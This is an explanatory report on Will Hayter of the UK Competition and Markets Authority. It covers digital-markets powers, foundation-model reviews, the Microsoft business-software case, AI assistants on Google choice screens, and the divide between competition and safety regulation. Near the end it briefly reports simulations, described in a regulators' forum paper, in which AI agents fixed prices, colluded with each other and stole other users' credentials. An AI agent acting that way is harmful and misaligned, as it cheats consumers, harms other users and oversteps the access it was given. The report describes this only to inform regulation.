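# Will Hayter on competition, innovation and AI risk

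## Who Will Hayter is and what powers he works with

Will Hayter is Executive Director for Digital Markets at the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), the UK's competition and consumer regulator. He leads the work in which the CMA can write binding rules for the largest technology companies, including Google and Apple. Since 2023 he has also spoken for the regulator on artificial intelligence, especially foundation models, the AI systems behind chatbots and AI assistants. Developers train these models on very large amounts of data and can then adapt them to many tasks.

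"We are certainly not aiming to regulate AI," Hayter told MPs in October 2023 (Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2023). The CMA's concern is whether a few firms will end up controlling the technology and whether its users get a fair deal. Some critics say the CMA slows AI innovation in Britain. Others say it is so gentle with large technology companies that it lets them entrench their positions. To judge either complaint, one needs to know what Hayter can do and which statements made in the CMA's name are his. The CMA's chief executive, Sarah Cardell, speaks on the same subjects, and the CMA publishes long reports that no individual signs.

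### Career

Hayter started in strategy consulting. He then worked as a project director at Ofcom, the communications regulator, and became the first director of the UK Regulators Network, according to the speaker's note for WIG's *Virtual Live Briefing* (2022), a talk he gave to a membership body for government and business. At the CMA he led market studies, which are inquiries into how a whole market works, on statutory audit and on price comparison websites. He appeared before a House of Lords committee on AI in 2017 because of the comparison work. He later pointed out to MPs that this was the year researchers invented the transformer, the design behind today's foundation models.

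He went on to run the CMA's policy and international work, and also served as a director of the Transition Hub at the Cabinet Office and 10 Downing Street. In 2021 the government set up the Digital Markets Unit inside the CMA, and Hayter has worked there from the beginning, according to *Press Gazette meets the UK civil servant trying to regulate Google* (Ponsford, 2026). Because Parliament had not yet passed the law the unit was set up to apply, the unit ran "in shadow form", as Hayter wrote in *CMA's Digital Markets Unit*, an early article that is partly a job advertisement. The CMA made him executive director on 1 February 2024, with a seat on its board, according to its official biography of him, *Will Hayter*.

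### What the law lets the CMA do

A competition regulator tries to stop firms from building up or abusing market power. A firm has market power when it can raise prices, worsen its terms or let quality fall without losing enough customers to make that unprofitable. The CMA's older tools are merger control, cases against cartels and abuse of dominance, studies of whole markets, and consumer law. Hayter conceded to the MPs that these tools had worked badly in digital markets, where power can build up quickly.

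Parliament responded with the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 (the DMCC Act), whose digital markets powers took effect on 1 January 2025. The Act allows the CMA to set rules in advance, but only for firms it has first designated. The CMA's *Summary of digital markets competition regime guidance* (2024) describes the designation process in detail.

The gate is strategic market status, or SMS. An SMS investigation can begin once the CMA has reasonable grounds to think a firm may qualify. The CMA then has nine months, plus three more for special reasons, and must consult the public on its proposed decision. The firm has to meet every one of these conditions:

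- It carries on a digital activity, such as internet search or app distribution, with a link to the UK.
- Its group turns over more than £25 billion worldwide or more than £1 billion in the UK.
- It holds substantial and entrenched market power in that activity, which the CMA judges by looking at least five years ahead.
- It has a "position of strategic significance". Great size is enough for this, and so is the dependence of many other businesses on the activity. The CMA can also rely on the firm's ability to steer how others behave, or to extend its power into other activities.

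That last possibility is close to what competition lawyers call leveraging, which means using a strong position in one market to gain an advantage in another. The turnover test excludes almost every start-up. The five-year forecast is harder to apply in a field that moves as fast as AI, and MPs pressed Hayter on what the CMA would do about a product that had launched three weeks earlier and was suddenly everywhere. He answered that gathering evidence and consulting would take the full nine months in many cases. A designation normally lasts five years, but he added that the CMA would want to lift it quickly if a new service undermined the firm's position.

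Once the CMA has designated a firm, it can impose a conduct requirement, a binding rule for that firm in the activity it was designated for. The rule must serve at least one of three aims: fair treatment of users, free choice between the firm's services and other firms', or enough information for users to decide well. It must also be of a type that the Act permits, such as a duty to trade on fair and reasonable terms. The CMA has to show that the rule is proportionate and no more onerous than necessary for its purpose, and it has to consult before imposing it.

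A pro-competition intervention can go further and change the structure of the market. The CMA must first investigate, again within nine months, and find that something about the activity is harming competition. It then has four months to make an order. The order could require the firm to make its service work with a competitor's, or to sell part of its business.

These powers are backed by fines, which Ponsford says can reach 10% of global revenue, or about $40 billion for Google. Hayter told him that he did not expect matters with Google to go that far, and described fines as a "backstop".

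The first designations covered Google in search and Apple and Google in mobile platforms, according to a post by the law firm Bristows, *From AI pricing algorithms to public procurement*. The clearest case of a conduct requirement that bears on AI came in June 2026, when the CMA ordered Google to let publishers keep their material out of its AI-written search answers and other AI features (Chan, 2026, *Google forced to allow news sites to opt out of AI scraping*). Hayter told Ponsford that, until then, a publisher could not withdraw from those answers without also losing traffic from ordinary search. Google has six months to build most of the controls. The CMA expects compliance reports every six months in the first year and annually after that.

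The CMA does much of its work without imposing orders. *On track* (Hayter, 2026) reports that by September 2026 the CMA had three conduct requirements in force, all on Google in search. On app stores, it had instead accepted commitments from Apple and Google, which are promises a firm offers in place of an imposed rule. It was running a voluntary process on cloud computing with Amazon and Microsoft, and had opened an SMS investigation into Microsoft's business software, a market that AI is entering quickly.

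This mix reflects what the CMA calls its participative approach, in which it discusses remedies with the regulated firm and others affected, and keeps fines in reserve. The government also issues a strategic steer, which sets out policy aims the CMA should have regard to while remaining operationally independent. Hayter does not decide alone. Cardell told peers in January 2025 that a committee of the CMA's board takes the decisions in SMS investigations (Communications and Digital Committee, *Corrected oral evidence*, 2025).

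### The CMA's reviews of foundation models

The CMA began studying foundation models in May 2023, well before it had any of these powers. Some 15 to 20 staff contributed over four months. The result, the CMA's *AI Foundation Models* (2023), came out on 18 September 2023 and proposed seven principles for the firms that build and use the models:

- Accountability: developers and deployers answer for the outputs that consumers receive.
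- Access: firms that want to compete can go on getting data, computing power, expertise and capital.
- Diversity: the market sustains different business models, including both open and closed ones. The developer of an open model publishes its trained parameters, so that others can run and adapt it; customers reach a closed model only through its owner's service.
- Choice: businesses have enough options to decide how they use foundation models.
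- Flexibility: customers can switch between models or use several at once.
- Fair dealing: firms do not win customers through anti-competitive bundling or by favouring their own products.
- Transparency: consumers and businesses get information about the risks and limits of what the models produce.

None of this is binding. Hayter told MPs that requirements under the new law could "give force to some of the principles", but the CMA can impose such requirements only on a firm it has designated, and only in the activity the designation covers. It could therefore enforce a general principle about foundation models through requirements on Google's search business.

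The CMA's *AI Foundation Models Update paper* (2024), published on 11 April 2024, moved switching under the heading of choice. It was also a good deal more worried. The CMA now named three linked risks:

1. Firms that control inputs such as computing power, data or skilled staff could withhold them. That would stop rivals from building competitive models, and it would also protect the firms' older businesses, such as search, from challengers that might use those models.
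2. Firms that control the routes to customers, through phones, search engines or office software, could steer people towards their own AI services. The CMA mentioned pre-installation and technical bundling as ways of doing so.
3. Partnerships between large firms and model developers could reinforce or extend the power that the large firms already hold. The CMA counted more than 90 partnerships and investments involving Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta, Apple and the chip supplier Nvidia.

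The risks are connected because several companies hold strong positions at both ends of the chain, and AI threatens some of their existing businesses. The CMA thinks these companies could have the means and the motive to shape the new markets.

The CMA worded this as a forecast of harm. The number of partnerships shows how entangled the industry had become, but not that any particular deal reduced competition, and the CMA accepted that such deals may be essential to independent developers. The update paper also describes a lively market, citing a Stanford research centre's count of over 120 foundation models released in roughly half a year. Later work has moved on to AI agents, which act on a consumer's behalf across several services. Greenberg Traurig's *AI and Consumer Markets* summarises a CMA discussion paper on these agents.

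### Which words are his

| Date | Item | How far it shows his own view |
|---|---|---|
| Undated, before the DMCC Act | Hayter's article on the Digital Markets Unit | Signed, but mostly describes the unit and recruits for it |
| 15 November 2022 | WIG briefing | A progress report on the unit; recording open to members only |
| 9 October 2023 | Letter to the House of Lords | Signed cover letter; the answers attached to it are the CMA's |
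| 25 October 2023 | Evidence to the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee | His own spoken answers on AI, given as a CMA official |
| 7 January 2025 | Evidence to the Communications and Digital Committee | Cardell leads, including on foundation models |
| 4 June 2026 | Interview with Ponsford | His own words, mainly about one rule for Google |
| 7 September 2026 (published) | Hayter's speech on the digital markets regime | The fullest first-person statement |

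The letter is the easiest of these sources to misquote, because most of it is written in the CMA's name rather than Hayter's. Hayter (2023) wrote a few short paragraphs to Baroness Stowell, who chaired the Lords Communications and Digital Committee, in reply to her questions about large language models. He attached several pages of answers, which use "the CMA" throughout. Even the part he signed is not purely personal, since its line about AI as a "catalyst for significant innovation and competitive disruption" appears almost word for word in the attached answers as a finding of the CMA's own review. He closed by saying that he looked forward to giving evidence in November, but Hayley Fletcher, a CMA director, appeared at the hearing on 21 November, according to the witness list in the Communications and Digital Committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2023).

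His appearance before MPs that October is better evidence of how he thinks, because he had to answer repeated questions on the spot. Asked what he would add to the bill that became the DMCC Act, he first said it was in good shape. Pressed again, he named one gap, which was that the new power to investigate algorithms applied to the digital markets regime but not to the CMA's ordinary competition and consumer work. The letter makes the same point in the CMA's voice and gives the example that the regulator could not make a business feed chosen prompts into its AI system and hand over the results. Hayter also told MPs that he had spoken the day before at a fringe event around the government's AI Safety Summit.

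In January 2025, by contrast, Cardell took the opening questions and raised foundation models and the inputs needed to build them. Hayter's contribution to that exchange was a practical remark about not imposing two sets of deadlines on small companies at once. Cardell also wrote the CMA's *Supporting growth and unlocking the opportunities of AI* (2024), a blog post from the previous November.

The 2026 speech is the closest Hayter comes to speaking for himself. He says that competition gets "less thoughtful attention" than it deserves, and that he disagrees with parts of a report on digital markets by the Institute for Public Policy Research, a think tank. Still, most of the speech's sentences begin with "we". He was speaking as the official in charge of the regime, so in defending its record he was also defending his own work.

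## His case on market power, open models and innovation

### From scarce inputs to closed models

The letter that Hayter (2023) sent to the House of Lords ends with an annex of little more than a page, which explains how AI markets could go wrong. The argument is the CMA's rather than his own, and it has four steps:

1. Some developers cannot get the inputs they need, such as computing power or data. Only a handful of firms can then build the leading foundation models and keep them up to date.
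2. With so few competitors, those firms gain positions of strength.
3. Their strength could give them both the ability and the incentive to offer closed models only, and to impose unfair prices and terms.
4. Weaker competition gives them less reason to innovate, and leaves less room for other firms to do so. Growth and productivity may suffer.

Every step is conditional. The CMA described the steps as uncertainties that might turn into risks, and stressed that AI was at an early stage. The third step depends on a developer's incentives as much as its ability. A developer with many competitors may publish a model to win users and outside help. Once those competitors are gone, it can earn more by keeping the model closed and charging for access.

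Open models matter in this argument because they limit the terms that the owner of a closed model can impose. A business that dislikes those terms can run an open model on its own machines, or pay another company to host it. A start-up can adapt an open model without paying to train one from scratch. How much this protects them depends on how good the open model is, and running it still takes computing power.

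Anyone can adapt an open model, including for harmful purposes, and its developer cannot recall it. In the letter, his January 2025 evidence and his 2026 speech, Hayter takes no position on whether releasing such models is safe, so it would be wrong to cite him as a supporter of open release in general.

The annex then covers markets in which companies use foundation models to make other products. The CMA worried about data feedback, in which a product with more users gathers more data about how people use it, improves faster and draws in still more users, until the market tips towards one supplier. It also worried that customers might be unable to switch between models or use several at once. Its other concerns were vertical integration, where one company makes both the model and the product built on it, and partnerships and leveraging, which its 2024 update paper set out more fully.

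In late 2026, the market looks like the first half of the scenario. Three American companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, have the strongest public models, all of them closed. The best open models are Chinese and some months behind. That lag hardly matters to a firm that wants help sorting invoices, but it matters a good deal to one that needs the best programming assistant it can buy, so open models only weakly constrain the leading companies when they sell to that kind of customer.

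The second half fits less well. AI has improved very quickly since 2023, which one would not expect if developers had little reason to innovate. In a submission to the CMA, Microsoft (2026) cited 900 million weekly users for OpenAI's ChatGPT and more than 900 million monthly users for Google's Gemini, and said that Anthropic's Claude was making considerable progress with businesses. Microsoft was arguing against regulation of its own products, and user numbers can't be used to judge whether prices or terms are fair, but they do show that several developers are competing for customers.

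In January 2025, Lord Knight suggested to the CMA that generative AI costs so much to develop that only a few wealthy companies can afford it, making an anti-competitive outcome inevitable. Cardell, not Hayter, replied, telling the Communications and Digital Committee that the CMA's job was to prevent that outcome. She also said that many British innovators would not produce a groundbreaking foundation model but might build something new on top of one. For those companies, the number of leading developers matters less than the terms on which they can use a model and switch to another.

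### Innovation that never reaches the market

At the same hearing, Baroness Wheatcroft asked Hayter how much harm the UK was already suffering from the problems his new powers address. He was reluctant to give a number, and she pressed him for one, saying "Consider yourself pushed."

He cited the CMA's earlier study of digital advertising, which put the cost of that advertising at about £500 per UK household and excess profits across the markets it covered at £2.4 billion. Both figures rest on data from 2018-19, and he warned that they would be different now. He said that "many of the most worrying harms" were harder to quantify because they consisted of innovation lost when new products could not get to market. He went only as far as saying that future innovation was "perhaps" the bigger prize.

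The £500 per household is the whole cost of the advertising, which businesses presumably recover through their prices, and they would still pay much of it in a perfectly competitive market. Excess profit, meaning profit above what investors need to make investing worthwhile, is closer to a measure of harm. The UK has roughly 28 million households, so £500 each makes about £14 billion. If both figures cover the same markets over one year, the excess profit was about a sixth of that.

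Neither figure measures anything about AI, since the data predate ChatGPT by several years and concern companies that sell advertising. They do show what entrenched positions might cost in an older digital market that AI assistants may now disrupt. More recently, the CMA (2025) reported that more than 200,000 UK firms had together spent over £10 billion on Google search advertising in the previous year, but this is also total spending, and the CMA did not say how much competition would reduce it.

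Forgone innovation is hard to measure because nobody can observe what would otherwise have been invented. A product that a dominant firm kept off the market has no sales or price, and the company that would have made it may never have been started. Economists can look for indirect evidence, such as falling investment in start-ups near a dominant firm's business, but investment also falls when the start-ups' ideas are bad.

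The same difficulty affects the case against regulation. Wheatcroft asked what Hayter would do if companies withheld new products from the UK, as they had in the EU. Hayter pointed out that Apple, when describing the rollout of Apple Intelligence, had cited uncertainty about the EU's interoperability requirement, a duty to make products work with other companies'. He could not see the CMA adopting a rule anything like it, because the CMA would first work through any requirement with the firm and others. A delayed launch is visible because customers elsewhere already have the product, but a start-up that never managed to enter the market leaves no such evidence. A regulator that counted only visible losses would therefore tend to do too little.

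### Microsoft's business software

The CMA comes closest to testing these ideas on AI in the Microsoft case. On 16 October 2026 it proposed to designate Microsoft as having SMS in business software. According to the CMA, more than one million UK businesses and public bodies use the products concerned (Salvador, 2026, *UK regulator proposes new oversight of Microsoft business software*).

The proposal covers five activities. The CMA's *Strategic Market Status Investigation into Microsoft’s business software ecosystem* (2026), the invitation to comment published when the case launched in May, describes each one and gives the UK figures below. Microsoft listed its competitors in reply.

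| Activity | Main Microsoft products | UK scale, from the CMA | Some rivals that Microsoft names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Productivity suite | Outlook, Word, Excel, PowerPoint, Teams | 20–30 million users in organisations | Google Workspace, Zoho, Slack |
| PC operating system | Windows 11 | 15–25 million users in organisations | macOS, ChromeOS, Linux |
| Server operating system | Windows Server | 30–40% of operating system use on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service | Several versions of Linux |
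| Relational database | SQL Server | $0.5–1 billion in revenue from bundles that include it | PostgreSQL, Oracle, MySQL |
| Security software | Entra ID, Intune, Defender | 20–30 million users in organisations | Okta, CrowdStrike |

In May the CMA suggested treating all five as a single activity, since organisations combine them to create a working environment for their staff. Microsoft rejects the grouping, arguing that the products serve different purposes and face different competitors. Its argument has some merit for servers, where it says Linux runs more than two-thirds of customers' processor cores on Azure, a figure that roughly matches the CMA's own range. The academic project Shaping Competition in the Digital Age supports bringing Microsoft under the regime, but it also warned that a single designation could obscure these differences when the CMA writes rules. Splitting the activities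 also has a drawback, because some of Microsoft's strength may come from how well the products work together.

Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant, spans the five. The CMA counted Copilot features inside Word, Excel and Outlook as part of the productivity suite, but did not decide how many of Microsoft's other AI products belonged in the case. The CMA had not settled the central AI question by October. Woollacott (2026) reports in *Microsoft’s business software practices under scrutiny by UK markets regulator* that the CMA plans further work on whether customers can freely choose the best AI tools, and whether Copilot's rivals compete with it on equal terms.

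A company that already uses Outlook, Word and Teams might consider another developer's assistant. To be useful, that assistant needs access to the company's emails and documents, and to the permissions that determine which employee may see which file. Microsoft controls the software interfaces for this access. If Copilot has deeper access, the rival will give worse answers even if its underlying model is better. Price could matter too, because a company that gets Copilot in a bundle would have to pay extra for the alternative. An assistant that is already switched on inside Word will also attract people who would never install another. As they use it, Copilot may learn from their habits and become harder to replace, which is the data feedback the CMA described in 2023.

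The CMA has not found that Microsoft is engaging in this kind of leveraging in AI. It said in May that it had formed no view on whether any of these issues warranted intervention, and it accepted that tight integration can improve security and performance. The evidence is firmer on cloud computing, where an earlier CMA inquiry found that the way Microsoft licenses its software for use on other companies' clouds was harming competition. Microsoft disputes that finding and says the market has changed drastically since the CMA gathered its evidence.

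On AI, Microsoft replied that Copilot is an optional extra that customers pay for and administrators control. It said customers can add AI tools from Google, Anthropic and others through the same interfaces Microsoft uses. If that is true of every interface that matters, it removes much of the technical concern, and the CMA can check whether it is true. The argument that rival assistants' popularity rules out entrenched power is weaker, because the user totals for ChatGPT and Gemini include consumers as well as businesses, while the CMA's case concerns only organisations. A worker may use ChatGPT every day at home and still be unable to connect it to their office email.

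A conduct requirement could act at several of these points:

- **Interfaces:** Microsoft would have to let rival products connect on fair terms, with allowance for security and privacy.
- **Bundles:** customers could buy a suite with or without a particular tool, without a commercial penalty for choosing a competitor's.
- **Defaults:** set-up screens and prompts would have to present alternatives neutrally.
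- **Cloud licences:** Microsoft would have to price its software fairly whichever company's cloud the customer used.

The second has a precedent. Microsoft gave the European Commission binding commitments to sell its office suites without Teams at a suitably lower price. Microsoft applies them worldwide, but the CMA points out that nobody can enforce them in the UK.

The CMA can impose a conduct requirement to prevent harm that has yet to emerge, without finding past or continuing harm. This partly solves Hayter's measurement problem, but the CMA must still show that a rule is proportionate, which Hayter said in his 2026 speech means acting only where benefits outweigh costs. Microsoft can estimate the cost of redesigning an interface, but the main benefit may be hard to value because it may be a product that nobody has built yet.

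Even a well-designed rule would not affect the start of the 2023 chain. It could help an AI developer reach office workers, but it would not supply the chips or data needed to train a leading model.

Timing is also in dispute. The Coalition for Fair Software Licensing, a campaign group, wants conduct requirements without delay. It expects AI to hurry customers into the cloud and lock more of them into Microsoft's products before they have had a proper choice. The CMA published a roadmap of areas where it might intervene with its proposed decision, according to its *Promoting competition and innovation in digital markets*. It also commissioned interviews with Microsoft's UK customers about how they buy software and whether they could switch, according to *Microsoft’s business software ecosystem* (2026). The consultation page for the *Proposed decision* (2026) shows that the CMA published the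 responses on 2 December. At least eight respondents are anonymous, which makes it hard for outsiders to weigh their interests. The CMA must decide by 13 February 2027.

### AI assistants on Google's choice screens

Defaults matter in search as well. A choice screen asks people to pick their default search service instead of leaving Google in place. The CMA wants choice screens on Android phones and in Google's Chrome browser. The argument is over whether AI assistants such as ChatGPT should appear on them.

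The CMA raised the possibility in June 2025, when it proposed designating Google in search. It included Google's AI-written search summaries but provisionally left out the Gemini assistant, saying that use of AI assistants was growing but still tiny compared with Google search. In January 2026 it proposed that a service would have to cover the full range of things people do with a search engine and offer search as a core part of its business.

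OpenAI (2026) objected that these criteria favoured traditional search engines. It argued that it would be a bad outcome if Google could point to chatbots as its most capable competitors while the choice screen excluded them. It cited the CMA's survey, in which two-thirds of consumers who used AI had used it to search the web. The CMA planned to show people about five popular services and seven chosen at random, but OpenAI wanted popularity alone to decide. That would benefit OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, but would do little for a new search engine that few people had heard of.

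In his September 2026 speech, Hayter described the disagreement over whether to include AI assistants on Google search screens, without taking a side. He said some respondents wanted them included because people's search habits had changed, while others thought assistants did not deliver what people expect from a search engine. On 23 September, about two weeks after publishing the speech, the CMA proposed to include assistants. Cardell said people were increasingly using them as their search service. But Koopman (2026), in *AI rivals not guaranteed spot on Google search screens under UK plans*, reports that the CMA was still consulting on the conditions, which could include technical and security requirements. People would see the screen when they first used an Android phone or opened Chrome, and once a year after that.

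Including assistants seems right if people use them for the same searches, but it may not make much difference. The International Center for Law & Economics argues that earlier choice screens, including one for browsers on Microsoft's Windows, had modest and short-lived effects. The CMA's *Proposed User Choice CR roundtable summary* mentions an extra 15 to 35 million users who would see the screen through Chrome on computers and Apple devices, but many of them may pick Google again. A publisher at that meeting asked what would happen when assistants moved from the browser into the device. If people start speaking to an assistant built into the phone, a choice of search engine in the browser may come too late. Google's *Response to CMA Consultation on Proposed Search Conduct Requirements* (2026) complains more broadly that some of the CMA's proposals for search were disproportionate and would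 damage the company's ability to innovate and invest in the UK.

### Concentration as a question of sovereignty

In the same speech Hayter said that competition and sovereignty meet in cloud computing "and increasingly I think AI-enabled business software". He argued that when businesses and public bodies rely on a few suppliers they cannot easily leave, the country faces strategic dependencies as well as higher bills. Competition could help the UK manage those dependencies by giving customers more choice and sustaining a wider range of suppliers. He added that the CMA had been advising the government on this as part of its work on public procurement.

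By saying "I think", he marks this as more his own view than most of the speech. It also suited the event, which was about growth and sovereignty and was hosted by the News Media Association and the campaign group Reset. He linked it to polling in the Institute for Public Policy Research's report, in which companies were more concerned about the market power of large platforms than about access to finance or talent. Such a poll can show that companies feel dependent, but not how exposed the country would be if a supplier raised its prices or withdrew a service.

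Competition can reduce dependence on one company without reducing dependence on one country. If a government department moves from Microsoft's cloud to Amazon's or Google's, it gains bargaining power and perhaps a backup, but its supplier is still American. Most of the large rivals listed in Microsoft's submission are American too. Hayter spoke of managing dependencies and of "excessive reliance on a small number of providers", and competition policy can plausibly help with both. A government that wanted British control over essential AI systems would need other tools, such as public investment or procurement. Open models might also help, since an organisation that holds a copy can keep running it if the developer withdraws its service, but Hayter did not mention them in the speech.

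## What he says about safety and trust

### What counts as a risk

Most of the AI risks that Hayter and the CMA describe are risks to customers. In the answers Hayter sent to the House of Lords in October 2023, the CMA sorted these risks by how soon they might happen. False information, AI-enabled fraud and fake reviews could harm people immediately, while the harm from entrenched market power would come later. The CMA blamed both kinds of harm on weak competition, but didn't explain why weak competition would lead to more fraud.

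Its annex gave a more convincing account, tracing much of the trouble to poor information. A developer may not explain its model clearly. Users may not realise that the model sometimes invents facts, and they have no independent measure of quality for comparing models. The company may have designed the product without considering users' interests, and they may have no redress when it lets them down.

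AI safety researchers often use "AI risk" to mean catastrophic misuse, such as help with building a biological weapon, or loss of control, in which an AI system escapes human oversight. Hayter doesn't discuss either of these in the letter or in his evidence to Parliament in October 2023 and January 2025. He came closest when MPs on the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee asked about the government's AI Safety Summit. He said the CMA had no part in the main event because the event was "very much a frontier safety-focused discussion", while the CMA dealt with competition and consumer protection. He hoped the summit and the events around it would build a shared understanding of the safety issues. When an MP raised the EU's AI Act, he said other people were thinking about the big questions of safety, security and data protection.

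The CMA had made the same distinction a month earlier in its first review of foundation models, leaving safety, security and privacy to the government and other regulators. Hayter's answers therefore show who he thinks is responsible for frontier safety, but not how serious he thinks the danger is, so they don't support either side of that debate.

### Five principles and the CMA's powers

In March 2023 the government published a White Paper that asked existing regulators to apply five non-binding principles to AI, instead of creating a new AI regulator. The CMA (2023), in *The Competition and Markets Authority’s response to government’s White Paper*, supported this approach but pointed out that regulators could not enforce the principles directly and would have to rely on existing duties that overlapped with them.

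The letter to the Lords matched powers to the first, second and fourth principles. The table's entries for the other two come from the White Paper response.

| Government principle | CMA power | Example from the CMA |
|---|---|---|
| Safety, security and robustness | Consumer law | Whether fraudsters could get round the systems Amazon and Google use to detect fake reviews |
| Appropriate transparency and explainability | Competition and consumer law | A powerful platform whose AI decides how prominently other firms appear |
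| Fairness | Competition and consumer law | A recommendation system that favours the platform's own products |
| Accountability and governance | Digital markets regime | An algorithm within the activity for which the CMA has designated a firm |
| Contestability and redress | Competition and consumer enforcement | A complaint to a regulator, which may lead to compensation |

The fake-review example shows how narrow the meaning of safety is within the CMA's remit. Shoppers rely on reviews, some sellers buy false ones, and the platforms use AI to catch them. If sellers can learn to evade the filter, shoppers are misled, and the platform may be breaking consumer law by doing too little to stop it. A filter that stops a chatbot from helping with weapons must also withstand people determined to get around it, but the CMA has no comparable duty to check that filter. The CMA acknowledged this, writing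 that it viewed safety through "narrow lenses".

The CMA also argued that in a market that works well, firms have the right incentives to test and secure their systems, because dissatisfied customers can leave. It made an exception for consumers who cannot judge a product's technical quality. The argument also fails when the harm falls on someone other than the customer. If a criminal uses an AI model to attack a hospital's computers, the criminal may be satisfied with the model, and the hospital cannot punish the developer by switching to a competitor.

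### Audits and tests

The Lords had asked whether the CMA could audit large language models, and named three types of audit:

- **Governance audit:** the auditor checks the firm's policies, its records and who is responsible for the system.
- **Empirical audit:** the auditor compares what goes into the system with what comes out, to measure its effects.
- **Technical audit:** the auditor examines the workings of the system, such as its code and data.

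The CMA replied that it would want the information for a governance audit in almost every case, and that it could carry out empirical and technical audits when needed. It had not audited any language models in the previous five years. It had completed about ten investigations of large systems that it considered comparable to governance and empirical audits, a minority of them purely for its own understanding. It did not claim any experience comparable to a technical audit.

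The CMA also did not plan to inspect models routinely. Even with its new powers, it expected mainly to review designated firms' own plans for checking their language models. Such a review can show that a firm has a sensible procedure, but the CMA would still depend on the firm to carry out the tests and report them honestly. At the time, the CMA had nine data scientists and nobody working solely on AI governance. Hayter told the Communications and Digital Committee that by January 2025 it had about 100 specialists in technology, data and business analysis.

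Hayter had told MPs that the CMA lacked the power to test AI in its ordinary competition and consumer work. The CMA wanted that power so that it could detect breaches, gather evidence, design remedies and check that they worked. The DMCC Act left most of this gap open. Under the Act, the CMA can require a firm to perform a specified test or demonstration only if it has designated the firm or is investigating whether to do so. That covers Google, Apple and, for the moment, Microsoft, but not OpenAI or Anthropic.

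The Act did strengthen consumer law in another way, by allowing the CMA to decide that a firm has broken the law and fine it without going to court. But the CMA still has no general power to order tests of the firm's AI in those cases. This matters little for a public chatbot, which CMA staff can prompt like anyone else, but more for systems that customers never see, such as pricing software. The CMA told the Lords that it struggled to get access to firms' internal interfaces and to get detailed descriptions of their training data.

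### Competition against privacy and security

Hayter gave MPs one example of competition conflicting with another aim, in this case privacy. Google planned to stop its Chrome browser from accepting third-party cookies, small files that let advertising companies follow people from one website to another. He called this a privacy improvement, "at least in principle". But the change would not affect Google in the same way as other advertising companies, so it could protect users while weakening Google's competitors. The CMA worked with the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection regulator, and accepted commitments from Google that let the CMA oversee the changes. Google later dropped the plan.

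In January 2025 he told peers that privacy and security were also "fair questions to raise" about the new regime. The CMA had hired outside specialists in both for an investigation into mobile browsers. That was sensible, because a dominant firm has a reason to exaggerate the security risk of letting competitors in, and a regulator without expertise cannot tell when the risk is real. Hayter did not say how much security he would give up for more competition, or the reverse. The CMA may soon have to decide, since a rule that opened office email to Copilot's rivals would also create new ways for confidential messages to leak.

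Open models raise the same conflict on a larger scale. Greg Clark, who chaired the MPs' committee, asked whether the CMA had a view on open source. Hayter answered that it could support competition but acknowledged the worries about safety and security. Clark then asked who decides whether the UK should favour or suppress it. Hayter said that was a matter for the government, and that the CMA had been passing on its views. He added that the CMA would not be the "out-and-out champion" of open source at the expense of everything else. *Oops AI did it again*, a commentary by the law firm Linklaters, says the CMA also acknowledged possible trade-offs with other policy aims in its 2024 update paper, using open-source models as an example.

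### Whether AI needs its own law

Lord Knight asked in January 2025 whether the CMA saw a need for legislation specifically on AI. Hayter replied, "So, in our area, no." The DMCC Act does not mention AI or any other technology. It relies on economic concepts such as market power, which apply whether a firm has power in an AI market or AI helps it gain power in another.

He then turned to the safety law that ministers were considering, which the CMA understood to be "more tightly focused as regards the critical safety end of things". He approved of this approach and compared it to the CMA's own practice of identifying and targeting the most acute risks, without a blanket rule that might hold back investment. He had warned MPs in 2023 that badly designed regulation could harm competition if only the largest firms could cope with it.

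The proposed AI law dates from the King's Speech of July 2024, in which the government promised to seek requirements for developers of "the most powerful artificial intelligence models", quoted in Bond's *Labour’s plans for AI regulation in the King’s speech*. Tech Monitor reported that ministers later delayed this narrow bill by at least a year to prepare a wider one that would also cover copyright. In January 2026 ministers returned to the existing regulators. Kendall and Kyle, in *How will regulators support safe AI-powered innovation*, asked 19 of them to publish plans and report on progress every year. The King's Speech of May 2026 contained no AI bill, according to IAPP's *King's Speech signals diffuse UK digital policy agenda but no AI bill* (2026).

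Breese's *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (2026) reported that by October the government was still struggling to agree on how far the rules should go. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) announced that ministers would explore protections, including against loss of control, through the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. Soon afterwards, according to Smith's critical comment piece *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (2026), the government tabled a clause that would give it broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. If Parliament passes the clause, it will have enacted part of the narrow safety law that Hayter expected through a cyber security bill.

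A general duty to test models before release looks unlikely. On 6 December Jonathan Reynolds, the Business Secretary, rejected one, arguing that Britain could lose access to the most advanced models as a result (Constantin, 2026, *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’*). He also said it was "not as easy" as passing a law to make the risks disappear (Corbett, 2026, *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*).

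Hayter's claim about his own area has held up. The CMA has imposed a rule on Google's AI-written search answers under an Act that does not mention AI. But he was describing a division of labour, and the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) found that the UK has no legislative framework for the other half, frontier AI safety. The government's AI Security Institute tests advanced models, but it is not a regulator and depends on developers' cooperation. The MPs listed ten gaps, including the lack of any statutory right of access to models and of any power to stop a release.

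Competition law cannot fill those gaps, because a firm's market power is a poor indicator of how dangerous its models are. A small developer with turnover far below the threshold for designation could release a model that helps people make weapons, while a dominant firm's model might be quite safe.

Some problems also involve both competition and safety. In March 2026 the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF), which brings together the CMA, the ICO, Ofcom and the Financial Conduct Authority, published a paper on AI agents. Lewis Silkin's *The DRCF's quiet warning to businesses on agentic AI* (2026) highlights its reports of agents that fixed prices, colluded with each other and stole other users' credentials. These were simulations, so they show what agents can do, not how often they do it in real trade. Still, in 2023 the CMA had called it "hypothetical" that pricing algorithms might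 learn to collude with no human intending it. The CMA can pursue a company for price fixing, and the ICO can act if personal data has leaked, but no UK regulator has a statutory duty to address the safety question of why the same model does both.

### AI agents under consumer law

The CMA's most developed work on trust applies consumer law to AI agents. It published this work as an institution, so nothing that follows can be attributed to Hayter personally.

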